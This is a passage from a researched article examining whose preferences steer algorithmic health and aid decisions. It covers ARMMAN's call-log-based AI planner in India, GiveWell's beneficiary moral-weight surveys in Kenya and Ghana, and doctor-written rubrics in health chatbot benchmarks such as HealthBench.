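That argument depends on the staff being right, which these experiments could not test. The researchers measured how faithfully a system follows a planner's instruction. If the planner is mistaken about who is at risk, a system can reproduce the mistake and still get a perfect score. Checking the planner's belief would take health records, and checking whether mothers share the planner's priorities would take a survey. ARMMAN already has the means to run the survey. For one field trial, its health workers completed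 phone interviews with 1,554 mothers or their counterparts in a comparison group. Such interviews could have included a question about which women should get a call first, and the answers would have given Kim and colleagues a second ground truth based on the mothers' own priorities.

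## What the mothers' listening records show

ARMMAN's planners did not ask mothers which women should get a call first, but the phone system logs every attempt to call a mother's number, the hour, whether anyone answered and how many seconds the message played. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for working out what people want from what they do. The inference is sound if the person knew the options, was free to choose and made the choice herself.

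Call logs have advantages over surveys. They cost almost nothing, grow every week, and include women who would never answer an interviewer. They also avoid some faults of spoken answers, such as people claiming out of politeness to understand a message. Scott, Ummer and colleagues (2021), in *Another voice in the crowd*, interviewed families who received recorded health messages from Kilkari, an Indian government program that ARMMAN now runs. One woman said she had found no difficult words in the messages, but then could not explain the Hindi terms for family planning and contraception.

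### What 30 seconds of listening can mean

SAHELI counts a woman as engaged if she listens to more than 30 seconds of one message a week. This threshold is low, since Behari and colleagues put the average message at 115 seconds. A woman who hangs up after 31 seconds misses almost three quarters of an average message but counts the same as a woman who hears all of it. According to *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), about 40% of the women in mMitra failed to reach even this threshold in half of the calls they answered.

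The log also records which phone number received a call but not who listened. Scott and colleagues interviewed 29 women whose numbers had medium to very high listening. In a third of the households, the woman was the main listener. In another third, her husband heard all or most of the calls, and in the rest, both heard some. One number belonged to a father-in-law next door, who listened to the messages and told nobody about them. Only two couples said they had ever discussed a message's content.

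The same problem affects mMitra. For *Public Health Calls for/with AI* (2023), Ismail, Thakkar and colleagues observed the health workers who phone the women on the AI system's list. The paper uses invented names for the organisations, but the details match mMitra and one author works for ARMMAN. A team leader estimated that husbands picked up about 40% of these calls.

A missed call is just as hard to interpret. The families in Scott and colleagues' study most often blamed work, either housework for the women or outside jobs for the men. Others had no phone credit, a flat battery or a broken speaker, or the woman had gone to her parents' home and left the phone behind. Some people did hang up because a message was too long, hard to follow or already familiar, but the log looks the same in every case. Sometimes the message never arrives, as mothers complained to ARMMAN's callers. On WhatsApp,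 a rule can block messages outside a 24-hour window. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (2026), which concerns a maternal health chatbot in Nigeria, found no peer-reviewed study of how much health messaging this rule blocks.

The log doesn't record disagreement either. Kilkari tells parents to give a baby nothing but breast milk for six months. In all but one of the families Scott and colleagues interviewed, the baby had also received something else, such as water or a herbal paste. The families still said they trusted the program and agreed with it. Many had understood "only breast milk" as "mainly breast milk". One woman noticed the conflict and followed her mother-in-law instead. Several husbands wanted to ask questions, and two women would have preferred their local health workers to do a better job of giving this information, but people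 can't express either wish by listening to a recording or hanging up.

### Learning the hour at which a mother answers

Call logs should be most useful for finding a convenient hour, because each attempt directly tests whether someone can take a call at that time, and the result is available immediately.

Kilkari has about three million subscribers at any one time and no record of when they prefer to be called. It tries each number up to nine times a week, at random hours, and still fails to reach about 23% of the women. Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, proposed a system that learns each woman's best hour separately. It divides the day into seven slots, gives each slot j a score, and calls in the slot with the highest one:

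$$\text{score}_j = \mu_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln \tau}{\nu_j}}$$

Here μⱼ is the share of calls in that slot that were answered, νⱼ is the number of calls tried in it, and τ is the total number of calls in all slots. The square root raises the score of slots with few attempts. Suppose that after 14 calls, a woman has answered two of three evening calls and missed the only morning call. The evening scores about 0.67 + 1.33 = 2.0 and the morning 0 + 2.3, so the next call goes out in the morning, because she may have missed the first one by chance. In a simulation based on the logs of 4,000 women in the state of Odisha, this method reduced the number of calls needed to reach a woman from 4.86 a week to about 2.5 by the sixth week.

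The gain in the field was much smaller. *Learning to Call* (Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a different algorithm in two districts of Odisha. The algorithm pools all the women's logs, on the assumption that a few common daily patterns explain most of the differences between the women. For three weeks in January 2025, everyone got calls at random hours. For the next two weeks, the algorithm chose the hours for 6,490 women, while 6,416 others still got calls at random hours.

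Women in the algorithm's group answered 46.3% of call attempts, compared with 44.8% in the other group. The algorithm's group was already ahead by 0.5 percentage points before the algorithm took over, so the algorithm's effect is closer to 1 point than to 1.5. The reported p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the algorithm made no difference) is 0.0006. But the test appears to treat every attempt as independent, and each woman could get several calls, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. The researchers also compared answer rates by time of day, leaving out the 41% of women in each group who answered most reliably and the 7% who answered least. Among the remaining women, the largest improvement was between 4:45 and 6:45 p.m., when they answered 36.0% of calls with the algorithm and 32.2% without it.

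The trial also gave reason to doubt that a program can learn the best hour to call each woman from her own record alone. Dasgupta and colleagues used the control group's logs to estimate what would have happened if Kilkari had called each woman in the slot that had worked best for her during the first three weeks. The women would have answered only 43.6% of attempts, a lower rate than with random hours. Three weeks of calls are too few to reveal one person's routine, so the hour that the pooled algorithm picks for a woman is partly a guess based on other women who answer at similar times.

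The trial measured whether somebody answered the call, not whether the mother listened. mMitra's developers told Ismail and colleagues that changing the hour of the messages had not increased engagement. mMitra asks women for a preferred hour when they register, but many are unsure, so the hospital supervisor suggests one, usually in the evening if the husband owns the phone. Neither Kilkari study compared the learned hours with the hours women would have named themselves.

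### Does more listening lead to better health?

SAHELI's reward function rests on the assumption that listening is good for mothers. Verma and colleagues conclude from their own project that listening is only an intermediate measure and that the real test is whether health behaviour improves. Two randomised trials are relevant to this question.

LeFevre, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a direct to beneficiary mobile communication program*, followed 5,095 pregnant women in Madhya Pradesh, 2,695 of whom were randomly assigned to get Kilkari's messages. About 65% of these 2,695 heard at least half of the content of the calls they answered, but the group as a whole was hardly more likely than the other women to feed their babies only breast milk (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.23). Their use of reversible contraception was 3.7 percentage points higher, mostly because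 more couples used condoms. A planner who saw only the listening totals could not have told which habit the messages changed.

Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested SAHELI's live calls. They randomly divided 34,453 women who had joined mMitra between October and December 2023 into two groups. The algorithm picked women from both groups, but health workers phoned only those picked from the first, and those picked from the second served as the comparison. Some months later, interviewers who did not know which women had received a call asked both sets about their health knowledge and habits.

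The calls affected listening, which rose by 3.6% among the women who got a call and fell by 8.5% in the comparison group. The effect on health is much less clear. The table shows some of the survey results for the first two of the three monthly cohorts.

| Survey answer | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
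| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Knew the baby's birth weight | 99.1% | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.777 |
| Heard mMitra's messages regularly | 71.3% | 72.8% | 0.663 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present the first three rows as significant improvements, although the p-value for iron is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Of the 22 results they list, two fall below that cut-off. If the calls had no effect and the questions were independent, the chance of getting two or more such results would still be about 30%.

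Another problem is that Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the birth weight question as a test of what mothers know, but the scoring accepted only weights of 2.5 kg or more as correct. A mother who accurately remembered that her baby weighed 2.2 kg got no credit. Since nearly all the mothers in both groups knew the weight, the difference between the groups must come from the weights they reported. The calls may have led to heavier babies, or the difference may be due to chance.

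The comparison also favored the calls somewhat. The algorithm picked 4,495 women for a call, and the researchers surveyed only from the 3,469 who answered, while the comparison group included women who might not have picked up. The researchers reduced this imbalance by pairing women to whom the algorithm gave a similar priority, and everyone surveyed had at least answered the interviewer's call. In the third cohort, they found no significant difference. They attribute this to the women already listening more, which left them little to learn from additional listening. That is plausible, but it also means that the same increase in listening does not always bring the same health benefit.

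The calcium result is the best evidence that the calls helped, and it is encouraging but weak. ARMMAN wrote the survey questions to match its own messages. Even the question about why a woman wanted to listen had correct answers, such as "guidance" and "doubts clarified". So the survey measured how much of the program's advice women had taken up, which may not be what they wanted from the program.

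### Silence in the logs

The trial is also a test of the claim that logs cover people whom surveys miss. Of the 3,397 women who qualified for the survey, 1,551 (46%) answered, while the logs had data on all 3,397. But the researchers had removed inactive numbers before the algorithm picked any women, which left 19,970 of the original 34,453. To qualify for a live call, a woman had to have answered at least one recorded message in the previous four weeks. The logs cover more women than the survey, but a woman who can rarely get to a phone is likely to be missing from both.

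Programs also differ in how they handle women who listen to little or nothing. Kilkari automatically removes a woman if she hears less than 25% of the messages for six weeks in a row. More than half of the women who joined in Odisha in January 2022 were out of the program within six months. Lalan and colleagues explain that a program of this size cannot use its capacity on wrong or disconnected numbers. But the rule has the same effect on a woman whose husband takes the phone to work as on one who has lost interest.

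mMitra keeps calling unless the woman opts out, because its staff worry about cutting off someone who wants the messages but can't get to the phone. This can also do harm. In one case, the messages kept coming to a man whose wife had died in childbirth, and a hospital supervisor learned of her death only when she phoned him. Ismail and colleagues found that the AI system's lists were particularly helpful for reaching women who had miscarried or lost a child. The caller could offer support and stop the messages. In those cases, the log was useful because it prompted somebody to phone and ask.

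### Which mothers should come first

Listening logs help to estimate how much a call would change each woman's listening, but even better logs would contain no information about whose listening should count for more. A woman who answers her phone is choosing between the call and whatever else she is doing, not comparing her own need with another woman's. The same log is therefore consistent with any choice of how much weight to give each woman.

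SAHELI gives every mother the same weight. Jain, Varakantham and colleagues learned from ARMMAN's staff that this gave similar priority to women with very different risks of pregnancy complications (*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, 2024). They designed a method called WHIRL to find better rewards using inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what reward function would explain an expert's decisions.

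No expert can decide by hand which of several thousand women should get a call each week, so the manager in charge of the calls looks at a summary of who got them over the past ten weeks and gives a general instruction, such as to move calls from low-risk to high-risk women. WHIRL rewrites the old call lists to follow that instruction, picking at random which women within those groups gain or lose a call, and then searches for the rewards that make the rewritten lists most probable. The manager then sees a simulation of the new policy and can accept or reject it.

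Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL in simulations with the records of 2,127 mothers and 71 calls a week. It spread the calls much more evenly than a simple handwritten rule did. The rule left 388 of 597 high-risk women with no chance of a call, while WHIRL left seven. But shifting calls between women often had little effect on listening. In one test, women who did not own their phones got 54% more calls and listened only 1% more.

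WHIRL recovers the manager's goals. It learns them from call lists that it has altered to fit the manager's instruction, and the mothers' behaviour enters only through estimates of how they respond to a call. Even the risk score reflects the staff's view of the women. A woman gets one point each for little schooling, low income and not owning a phone. ARMMAN had found that the score correlates strongly with later health, so it is a reasonable guide. But when Ismail and colleagues watched hospital supervisors register women in 2022, most supervisors didn't ask about income and instead estimated it from the husband's job or their own impression of the family.

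Jain and colleagues recognize that an expert may give a wrong instruction, and they rely on the simulation as the safeguard. It would show the manager whether the new policy sent calls to women she had not meant to favor. But if she is wrong about which women need the calls, the simulation will look right to her.

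## Surveys that asked aid recipients in Kenya, Ghana and India

Researchers can't learn from a phone log how a mother would weigh her own need against another woman's, so they have to ask. GiveWell, an American nonprofit that decides which health and aid programs its donors' money should support, hired the research organisation IDinsight to ask poor people in Kenya and Ghana how many cash grants to families in their community would be worth as much as saving one more child's life. The survey involved no AI, but it measured the gap between a funder's values and those of people like its beneficiaries, which the maternal health project in India did not measure. The answers could affect a lot of money, since GiveWell directed $397 million to global health and development programs in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power*.

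GiveWell has to compare programs that do different kinds of good, such as preventing malaria and handing out cash. It uses moral weights, which set how much one kind of benefit counts relative to another. The unit is the value of doubling a very poor person's consumption of goods and services for one year. For several years, staff members each proposed their own weights and GiveWell used the median. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) lists the weights for August 2019 as 47 units for averting the death of a child under five and 85 for averting the death of anyone older.

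Some GiveWell staff built models that included life expectancy, the grief a death causes and what people contribute economically at different ages. Others looked at how governments make the same judgement. GiveWell also asked a few donors, who mostly preferred to leave the question to the staff. But it knew of no study that had asked people in sub-Saharan Africa how they would trade money against the risk of death. GiveWell (2025) acknowledges that its staff have limited insight into the lives of the people its programs affect.

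### What the interviewers asked

IDinsight spent 2018 testing more than ten methods in Kenya. The answers changed a lot with the wording of the questions, but GiveWell paid $474,374 for a larger survey using the most promising methods. Between May and September 2019, interviewers spoke to 1,820 people from poor households in two Kenyan counties and two Ghanaian districts. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 44% of them could read and write. Their consumption averaged roughly $300 a year.

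GiveWell's *IDinsight — Beneficiary Preferences Survey (2019)* notes that the respondents resembled the beneficiaries of GiveWell's charities but were not among them. Only 16% had ever received a cash transfer from a government or charity, so most had to judge the value of a cash grant without having received one. Adults answered on behalf of children under five.

One method was contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something in an imagined situation. Interviewers described a new disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would reduce this to 15. They asked what the respondent would pay for the medicine, in small instalments over the ten years. Parents also answered for one of their children. The average was about $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. Dividing the payment by the reduction in risk gives what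 economists call the value of a statistical life:

$$\text{value of a statistical life} = \frac{\text{payment}}{\text{reduction in risk}} = \frac{\$204}{5/1000} \approx \$40{,}800$$

If 200 parents each paid $204, they would together pay about $40,800 and one fewer child would die on average, though none of them would have named a price for a particular child.

The other method was a choice experiment, in which respondents decided for their community instead of for themselves. IDinsight's *Save a life or receive cash?* (2019) gives the wording. Program A saves six young children and gives $1,000 each to five very poor families. Program B saves five children and gives $1,000 to a larger number of families, which the interviewers varied. The respondent is therefore weighing one child's life against some number of extra grants. Redfern and colleagues analysed the choices with a formula that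 has the same form as Bradley–Terry:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(a\,\Delta L + b\,\Delta C)$$

ΔL is how many more children program A saves than program B, and ΔC is how many more grants it makes (negative when B makes more). The researchers chose the values of a and b that make the observed choices most probable. The ratio a/b, about 91, is the number of grants valued as much as one child's life. As with a reward model, the formula assumes that everybody shares the same a and b. Other choices, such as between saving 300 children under five and saving 500 adults aged 19 to 40, showed how respondents valued lives at different ages.

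### The estimates beside the staff's weights

IDinsight converted dollars into moral weights by dividing them by $286, its estimate of the cost of doubling one poor person's consumption for a year.

| Source of the weights | Consumption doubled for a year | Death under five averted | Death at five or over averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, August 2019 | 1 | 47 | 85 |
| Respondents, willingness to pay | 1 | 143 | 118 |
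| Respondents, choice experiments | 1 | 318 | 167 |

Respondents put more value on preventing deaths than the staff did. They also valued saving a young child more than saving an older person, the reverse of the staff's ranking. The central estimates in IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, which are halfway between the results of its two methods, are 4.9 times the staff median for a young child and 1.7 times for an older person.

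The surveys give firmer evidence of how respondents ranked the ages than of the exact ratio between them. Staff had valued a young child's life at a little over half of an older person's, partly because adults support others. Respondents valued it at 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as an older person's, and young children ranked first under every method IDinsight tried. In interviews, people spoke of the life a child still has ahead and of a duty to protect the weakest. The choice experiments produced a negative value for people over 40, and the 1.9 figure excludes that group. Redfern and colleagues advise against taking the negative value literally, because no respondent argued that older people's lives were a bad thing.

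The size of the gap between lives and income is much less certain, because people were willing to pay more for a larger reduction in risk, but not proportionally more. Redfern and colleagues compared respondents who first heard about a medicine that would save 5 in 1,000 people with those who first heard about one that would save 10 in 1,000. People offered only 48% more for the second medicine. Because the formula divides what people would pay by the reduction in risk, asking about the better medicine lowered the value of an adult's life from about $90,000 to $67,000 (in dollars adjusted for local prices). In a small earlier pilot, people would pay only twice as much for a vaccine that was 30 times as effective, which would cut the value of a life to a fifteenth, well below the staff's figure.

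One problem is that only 34% of respondents could say on the first try that a 1 in 100 risk of death is greater than 2 in 1,000. The estimates exclude the roughly 38% who failed easier tests, but they don't exclude people for getting this question wrong. Studies in rich countries find the same difficulty, so it isn't limited to poor or less educated people. Surveys in Tanzania and Burkina Faso produced similarly high values of life, which supports the finding, but surveys that ask what people would pay to reduce small risks share this weakness.

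### Two programs that change places

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programs that cost the same. A bed-net program would prevent the deaths of 10 children under five, and a cash program would double the consumption of 800 people for a year. This example uses the real weights with invented outcomes.

| Weights | Bed nets | Cash | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff | 10 × 47 = 470 | 800 | Cash |
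| Willingness to pay | 10 × 143 = 1,430 | 800 | Bed nets |
| Choice experiments | 10 × 318 = 3,180 | 800 | Bed nets |

The ranking changes once a child's life is worth more than 80 units. A disagreement about age can also reverse a ranking. If the alternative to the bed nets would avert seven deaths among older people, it scores higher than the bed nets under the staff's weights (595 to 470) but lower under the willingness-to-pay weights (826 to 1,430).

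The scores of real programs are often too far apart for this to happen. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* estimates that $10,000 could double the consumption of about 15 people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. The staff's old weights already favor the malaria program by 94 to 15. The choice of weights matters when scores are closer together. IDinsight found that using the respondents' weights in full would substantially reorder GiveWell's recommended charities and move those that save young children to the top.

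### The respondents who never chose the cash

The larger numbers come from the choice experiment, and they depend heavily on people who refused every offer of cash. When a respondent kept choosing to save the extra child, interviewers raised the number of cash grants, up to 10,000, or $10 million. About 38% of respondents, whom IDinsight calls never-switchers, still chose the child. Another 8% chose the cash every time, and 54% switched from the child to the cash at some point.

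A never-switcher's choices do not depend on the cash, so b is zero in the formula and the value of a life, a/b, has no upper limit. Vacchablogga's *beneficiary preferences*, a philosophical critique of the survey, points out that a single such person makes the average value infinite. Capping the extreme answers would avoid this, but somebody has to choose the cap, and choosing the right one requires knowing much of what the survey was meant to find out.

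The median is less fragile, but it also depends on whether the never-switchers are counted. About half of those who switched did so at $30,000 or less for a child's life. Together with the people who always chose cash, they make up about 35% of respondents, so the median respondent valued a child's life at more than $30,000, or about 105 units, which is more than twice the staff's weight. Without the never-switchers, that group makes up 56% of the remaining respondents, so the median drops to $30,000 or less.

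The two countries also differed sharply. In Ghana 52.1% of respondents never switched, compared with 23.8% in Kenya. The choice experiment gave about $201,000 for a child's life in Ghana and $14,500 in Kenya, but the standard errors were several times as large as the estimates. The Kenyan figure equals 51 units, close to the staff's 47, and would put the cash program back in first place in the example above. The results do not simply mean that Ghanaians place more value on children, because when asked what they would pay for medicine, Kenyans valued a young child's life at about 1.6 times the Ghanaian figure.

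Many decision-makers at GiveWell initially suspected that the survey results reflected respondents' confusion. Some 88% of respondents passed both standard checks, rejecting a program that was worse on both cash and children saved and giving the same answer when a question was repeated. This seems to count against confusion, but someone who ignored the cash because they had misunderstood it would also pass both checks by always choosing the program that saved more children.

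People's explanations of their choices are better evidence. Many said that a life and a sum of money cannot be compared, often for religious reasons. One woman in Migori, Kenya, said that life "cannot be valued using cash". If that is her principle, she has answered the question fully, and better questions will not uncover an exchange rate between lives and money. IDinsight notes that such reasoning directly opposes GiveWell's utilitarian approach, which adds up benefits of different kinds.

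Other never-switchers had different reasons. Redfern and colleagues found that some doubted how the cash would be handed out or used, which is an objection to the program rather than a view about the worth of money. Some may have worried about sounding callous. GiveWell points out that poor households generally pay little for preventive medicine, which suggests that people value health less in practice than they say in surveys. But it warns against relying on this evidence, since people may not know how well the medicine works. A parent can also spend little on prevention and still believe that a public program should never let a child die to hand out cash.

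### Better questions, similar answers in 2025

In January 2025, GiveWell paid IDinsight $299,083 to look for better methods. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* names the never-switchers as one of the main problems with the earlier survey, because how GiveWell handles them greatly affects the weights. GiveWell also wanted to know how people value other benefits, such as treatment for anaemia and access to contraception.

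IDinsight began with interviews in Homa Bay, Kenya, in March. It then ran larger pilots in Machakos, Kenya, and Bahraich, Uttar Pradesh, India, in May and June. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* lists the techniques it tried. To check understanding, interviewers asked respondents to explain the question back and say how certain they were of their answers. To make imagined choices more realistic, they gave respondents time to think and read them a "cheap talk" script, a standard warning that people tend to answer differently when nothing real is at stake. They also tried rewarding honest answers with techniques such as the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people to predict what others will say and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

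The new techniques did not make the answers more consistent than in 2019. In Kenya, about a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash grants would outweigh one more child's life, almost the same share as six years earlier. Random confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation. Politeness or a shared misunderstanding could produce the same share twice, but the new techniques were meant to reduce both, so the result makes it more plausible that these respondents were acting on a moral principle.

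Respondents resisted the questions about other benefits even more. Many refused to name any number of grants that would outweigh treating anaemia in children. Nearly all said that no amount of cash would make them choose a program that left a young woman without access to family planning. Since anaemia is rarely fatal, the refusals cannot all come from a belief that life is sacred. Some people may object to trading any form of health care for cash.

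IDinsight recommended going back to the contingent valuation questions of 2019, because questions about payment have a clearer structure and produce numbers that are easier to interpret. For family planning, it suggested combining them with a guided exercise in which people picture the situation, and also trying group discussion. Nobody can be a never-switcher on payment questions, because a mother can only offer the money she has or expects to have, however sacred she considers her child's life. Her answer is therefore always a finite number, and it partly reflects how poor she is.

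### How much the answers counted at GiveWell

In November 2019, GiveWell raised the weight of a death averted to 100 units at any age. This reverses the ranking in the example, so the bed nets would now rank first by 1,000 to 800. But IDinsight's central estimates correspond to about 230 units for a young child and 142 for an older person. GiveWell therefore moved a little over a quarter of the way from its staff's weights towards the respondents', and it did not adopt their view that young children should come first. It attributed the direction of the change to the survey and to other arguments for giving more weight to health. The new weights had no major effect on how it divided its funding that year.

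A year later, GiveWell (2020) asked about 70 of its largest donors, most of them men, how they would choose between saving people of different ages. It then made a new curve for the value of a life at each age, giving 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 10% to the earlier weights of one staff member whose views were near the median, and 30% to years of life lost, a standard measure based on how long a person could still expect to live.

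The third component was partly a proxy for the survey in Kenya and Ghana. GiveWell thought the survey's results by age were too erratic to use, since they put seven- and eight-year-olds far above children of six and nine. The respondents' answers about age therefore affected the curve only through this component, which roughly resembles them.

The donors' 60% share applies only to how GiveWell compares deaths at different ages, though some critics have taken it to cover all of GiveWell's moral weights. GiveWell did not ask the donors to compare deaths with income, and for that comparison it kept its 2019 ratio of 100 to 1. GiveWell has said that this ratio came from both the survey and its other work, without giving a percentage for each.

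GiveWell had practical reasons for relying on donors. It wanted separate values for newborns and one-year-olds, which the survey did not provide, and donors were quick and easy to ask. It also wanted donors to know what their money was paying for. GiveWell did not trust the survey to give a coherent and accurate picture of people's preferences. It thought the never-switchers' answers might be sincere but did not help it divide a budget.

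Another reason, which GiveWell calls relatively minor, was that the answers might rest on opinions it fundamentally disagreed with. That is a reason to give people's views less weight even if the survey had measured them perfectly. OpenAI's screening of labellers by their agreement with its researchers could have a similar effect.

The donors' large share did not push the age weights away from the respondents' views. GiveWell's page on its current weights gives 134 units for a child aged five to nine, 84 for a newborn and 86 for a 40-year-old. For malaria deaths, a child under five counts for 116 and someone older for 73. This ratio of 1.6 is within the respondents' range of 1.2 to 1.9.

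Survey respondents had, on the whole, suggested that GiveWell undervalues saving lives relative to raising incomes, but GiveWell has since accommodated donors who hold the opposite view. In a podcast recorded in June 2025, it said it would apply a lower standard to programs that raise incomes, to suit donors who think income is worth twice as much as GiveWell's weights imply. Doubling the weight of income is the same as cutting the weight of a death from 100 to 50, which is about the weight the staff had given a young child's death in 2019. GiveWell's chief executive said that the weights are "not true in an objective sense", and a colleague added that people in the field whom she respects keep suggesting that GiveWell undervalues income.

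GiveWell compares the good a program does per dollar with the good done by giving cash to poor people. In late 2025, GiveWell (2025) generally required a program to do eight times as much good as cash. The bar was six times for programs that raise incomes (GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025*, 2025). In May 2026, GiveWell (2026) lowered its general bar to six. It sets this bar partly by how much money it expects to have, so the change does not mean its values have shifted. GiveWell announces no new moral weights on its cost-effectiveness page, updated in September 2026.

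The respondents may yet get more influence, because IDinsight understands that GiveWell is preparing to ask about these preferences in upcoming surveys. GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) describes contracts signed in July with two research organisations, IDinsight and Innovations for Poverty Action, for $6 million to $20 million of survey work over three years. The surveys it lists as under way concern malnutrition, bed nets, vitamin A and vaccination. In January 2025, GiveWell forecast only a 15% chance that the results of another preferences survey, if it funded one, would change the weight of a young child's death relative to income by more than half.

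### The same substitution in a reward function

Moral weights can go straight into a reward function of the kind that SAHELI's planner maximises. For a program that affects both deaths and incomes, it could read:

$$R = w_1 D_{\text{under 5}} + w_2 D_{\text{5 and over}} + C$$

Each D is the number of deaths averted in that age group, and C is the number of people whose consumption doubles for a year. Replacing the staff's weights with those from the willingness-to-pay answers would raise w₁ from 47 to 143 and w₂ from 85 to 118, and nothing else in the system would have to change.

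The effect could be much more drastic than it was at GiveWell. Suppose an automated planner divides a budget between the bed-net and cash programs from the example, and twice the money always brings twice the results. The planner would put the entire budget into cash if w₁ were 79 and into bed nets if it were 81. GiveWell treats its estimates as very rough, considers other factors and avoids large swings from year to year. A planner that only maximises R does none of this, so the wide range of the survey's estimates matters a great deal. The estimates for a young child run from 51 units, based on the Kenyan choices alone, to about 700, based on the Ghanaian ones.

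This formula cannot represent the principle of respondents who never switched to cash, because with any finite w₁, enough cash outweighs a child's life. A planner could follow their principle by choosing the program that prevents the most deaths and comparing income only to break a tie. Poor families would then get cash only when no other program would save more lives, but the 62% of respondents who accepted cash at some point did not ask for that.

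Preference-based fine-tuning would hide the disagreement among respondents. Suppose a developer used the survey's most extreme question as a preference pair, with one more child saved on one side and $10 million in grants on the other, and everyone who had switched to cash in an earlier question still chose it. With Kenyan labels, 23.8% choose the child, and the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.238/0.762) ≈ −1.16, so the reward model scores the cash higher. With Ghanaian labels, 52.1% choose the child, and the gap is about +0.08, so the reward model scores the child slightly higher. With both countries' labels combined, the gap is −0.49. The reward model would learn a mild preference for the cash, just as it would if every respondent had been unsure and had chosen the child 38% of the time.

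## Health chatbots: doctors who grade them and caregivers who use them

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Unlike the mothers on ARMMAN's call lists, many of them use the AI system themselves and could say whether an answer helped. But OpenAI relies on a network of just over 260 doctors to define a good answer. The doctors stand in for the patients and know things that most patients do not.

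Caregivers also stand in for patients, as when a daughter asks a chatbot about her mother's medicine or a parent asks about a baby's reflux. The chatbot then has only the caregiver's account, and the patient may not know the conversation took place.

### How HealthBench turns doctors' judgements into a score

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 as a public test of how well language models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of the diseases the test covers, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries developed HealthBench's 48,562 grading criteria.

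Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 criteria according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese counterpart to HealthBench. A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty of up to 10 if it describes something a good answer should avoid. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, checks the criteria one at a time and awards all of the points or none. The score for a conversation is

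$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and mₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1.

Suppose a pregnant woman asks which fish are safe to eat, and a doctor's rubric gives 8 points for naming high-mercury fish to avoid, 5 for naming safe fish and 3 for advising her to cook fish thoroughly. An answer that meets only the last two criteria scores 8/16 = 0.5. If the doctor had given the first criterion only 2 points, the same answer would score 8/10 = 0.8. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench offers no transparent rationale for such weights.

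The doctors also often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 such judgements by 186 of them. Agreement between doctors ranged from 55% to 75%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. Differences in how strict the doctors were explained only 2.4% of the variation, so replacing the harshest graders would change little. Most of the variation, 81.8%, was particular to the case and remained unexplained.

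Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes the HealthBench conversations as a mix of synthetic text and human testers' attempts to expose models' weaknesses, with some users written as laypeople. The conversations are not records of patients seeking help, and patients did not write the criteria.

### Newer tests have moved further from patients

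HealthBench no longer separates good models from weaker ones very well, so *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and re-runs medical benchmarks, dropped it in November. The project kept HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on HealthBench Professional, reports that the benchmark's 525 tasks come from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Clinicians from 50 countries took part. In the newer test, then, clinicians ask the questions as well as write the rubrics.

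Physicians' written answers scored 43.7 out of 100 on this test. The version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI offers to clinicians scored 59.0, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. *MDIA* points out that a company may have a conflict of interest when it both sells models and writes the test.

*InclusionMed* sorts benchmarks by whose needs they represent: patients and the public, health professionals, or administrators. It screened 388 candidates and built its index from five, none of them meant primarily for patients and the public. Of the 338 tasks in the index with an identifiable location, 318 were set in the United States. On HealthBench Professional, the ten highest-ranked models all did best on patient communication, with a median score of 69.1, compared with 55.5 for clinical decision-making. The communication scores are encouraging,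 but they measure how well the models meet doctors' standards, because doctors wrote those criteria too.

Beyond these public tests, OpenAI's physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026, and researchers turned their feedback into further rubrics. In another exercise, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians compared them with ChatGPT's. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every criterion, including how much an answer would help someone make a health decision. OpenAI does not mention any patients among the judges, although patients are the people who have to make those decisions.

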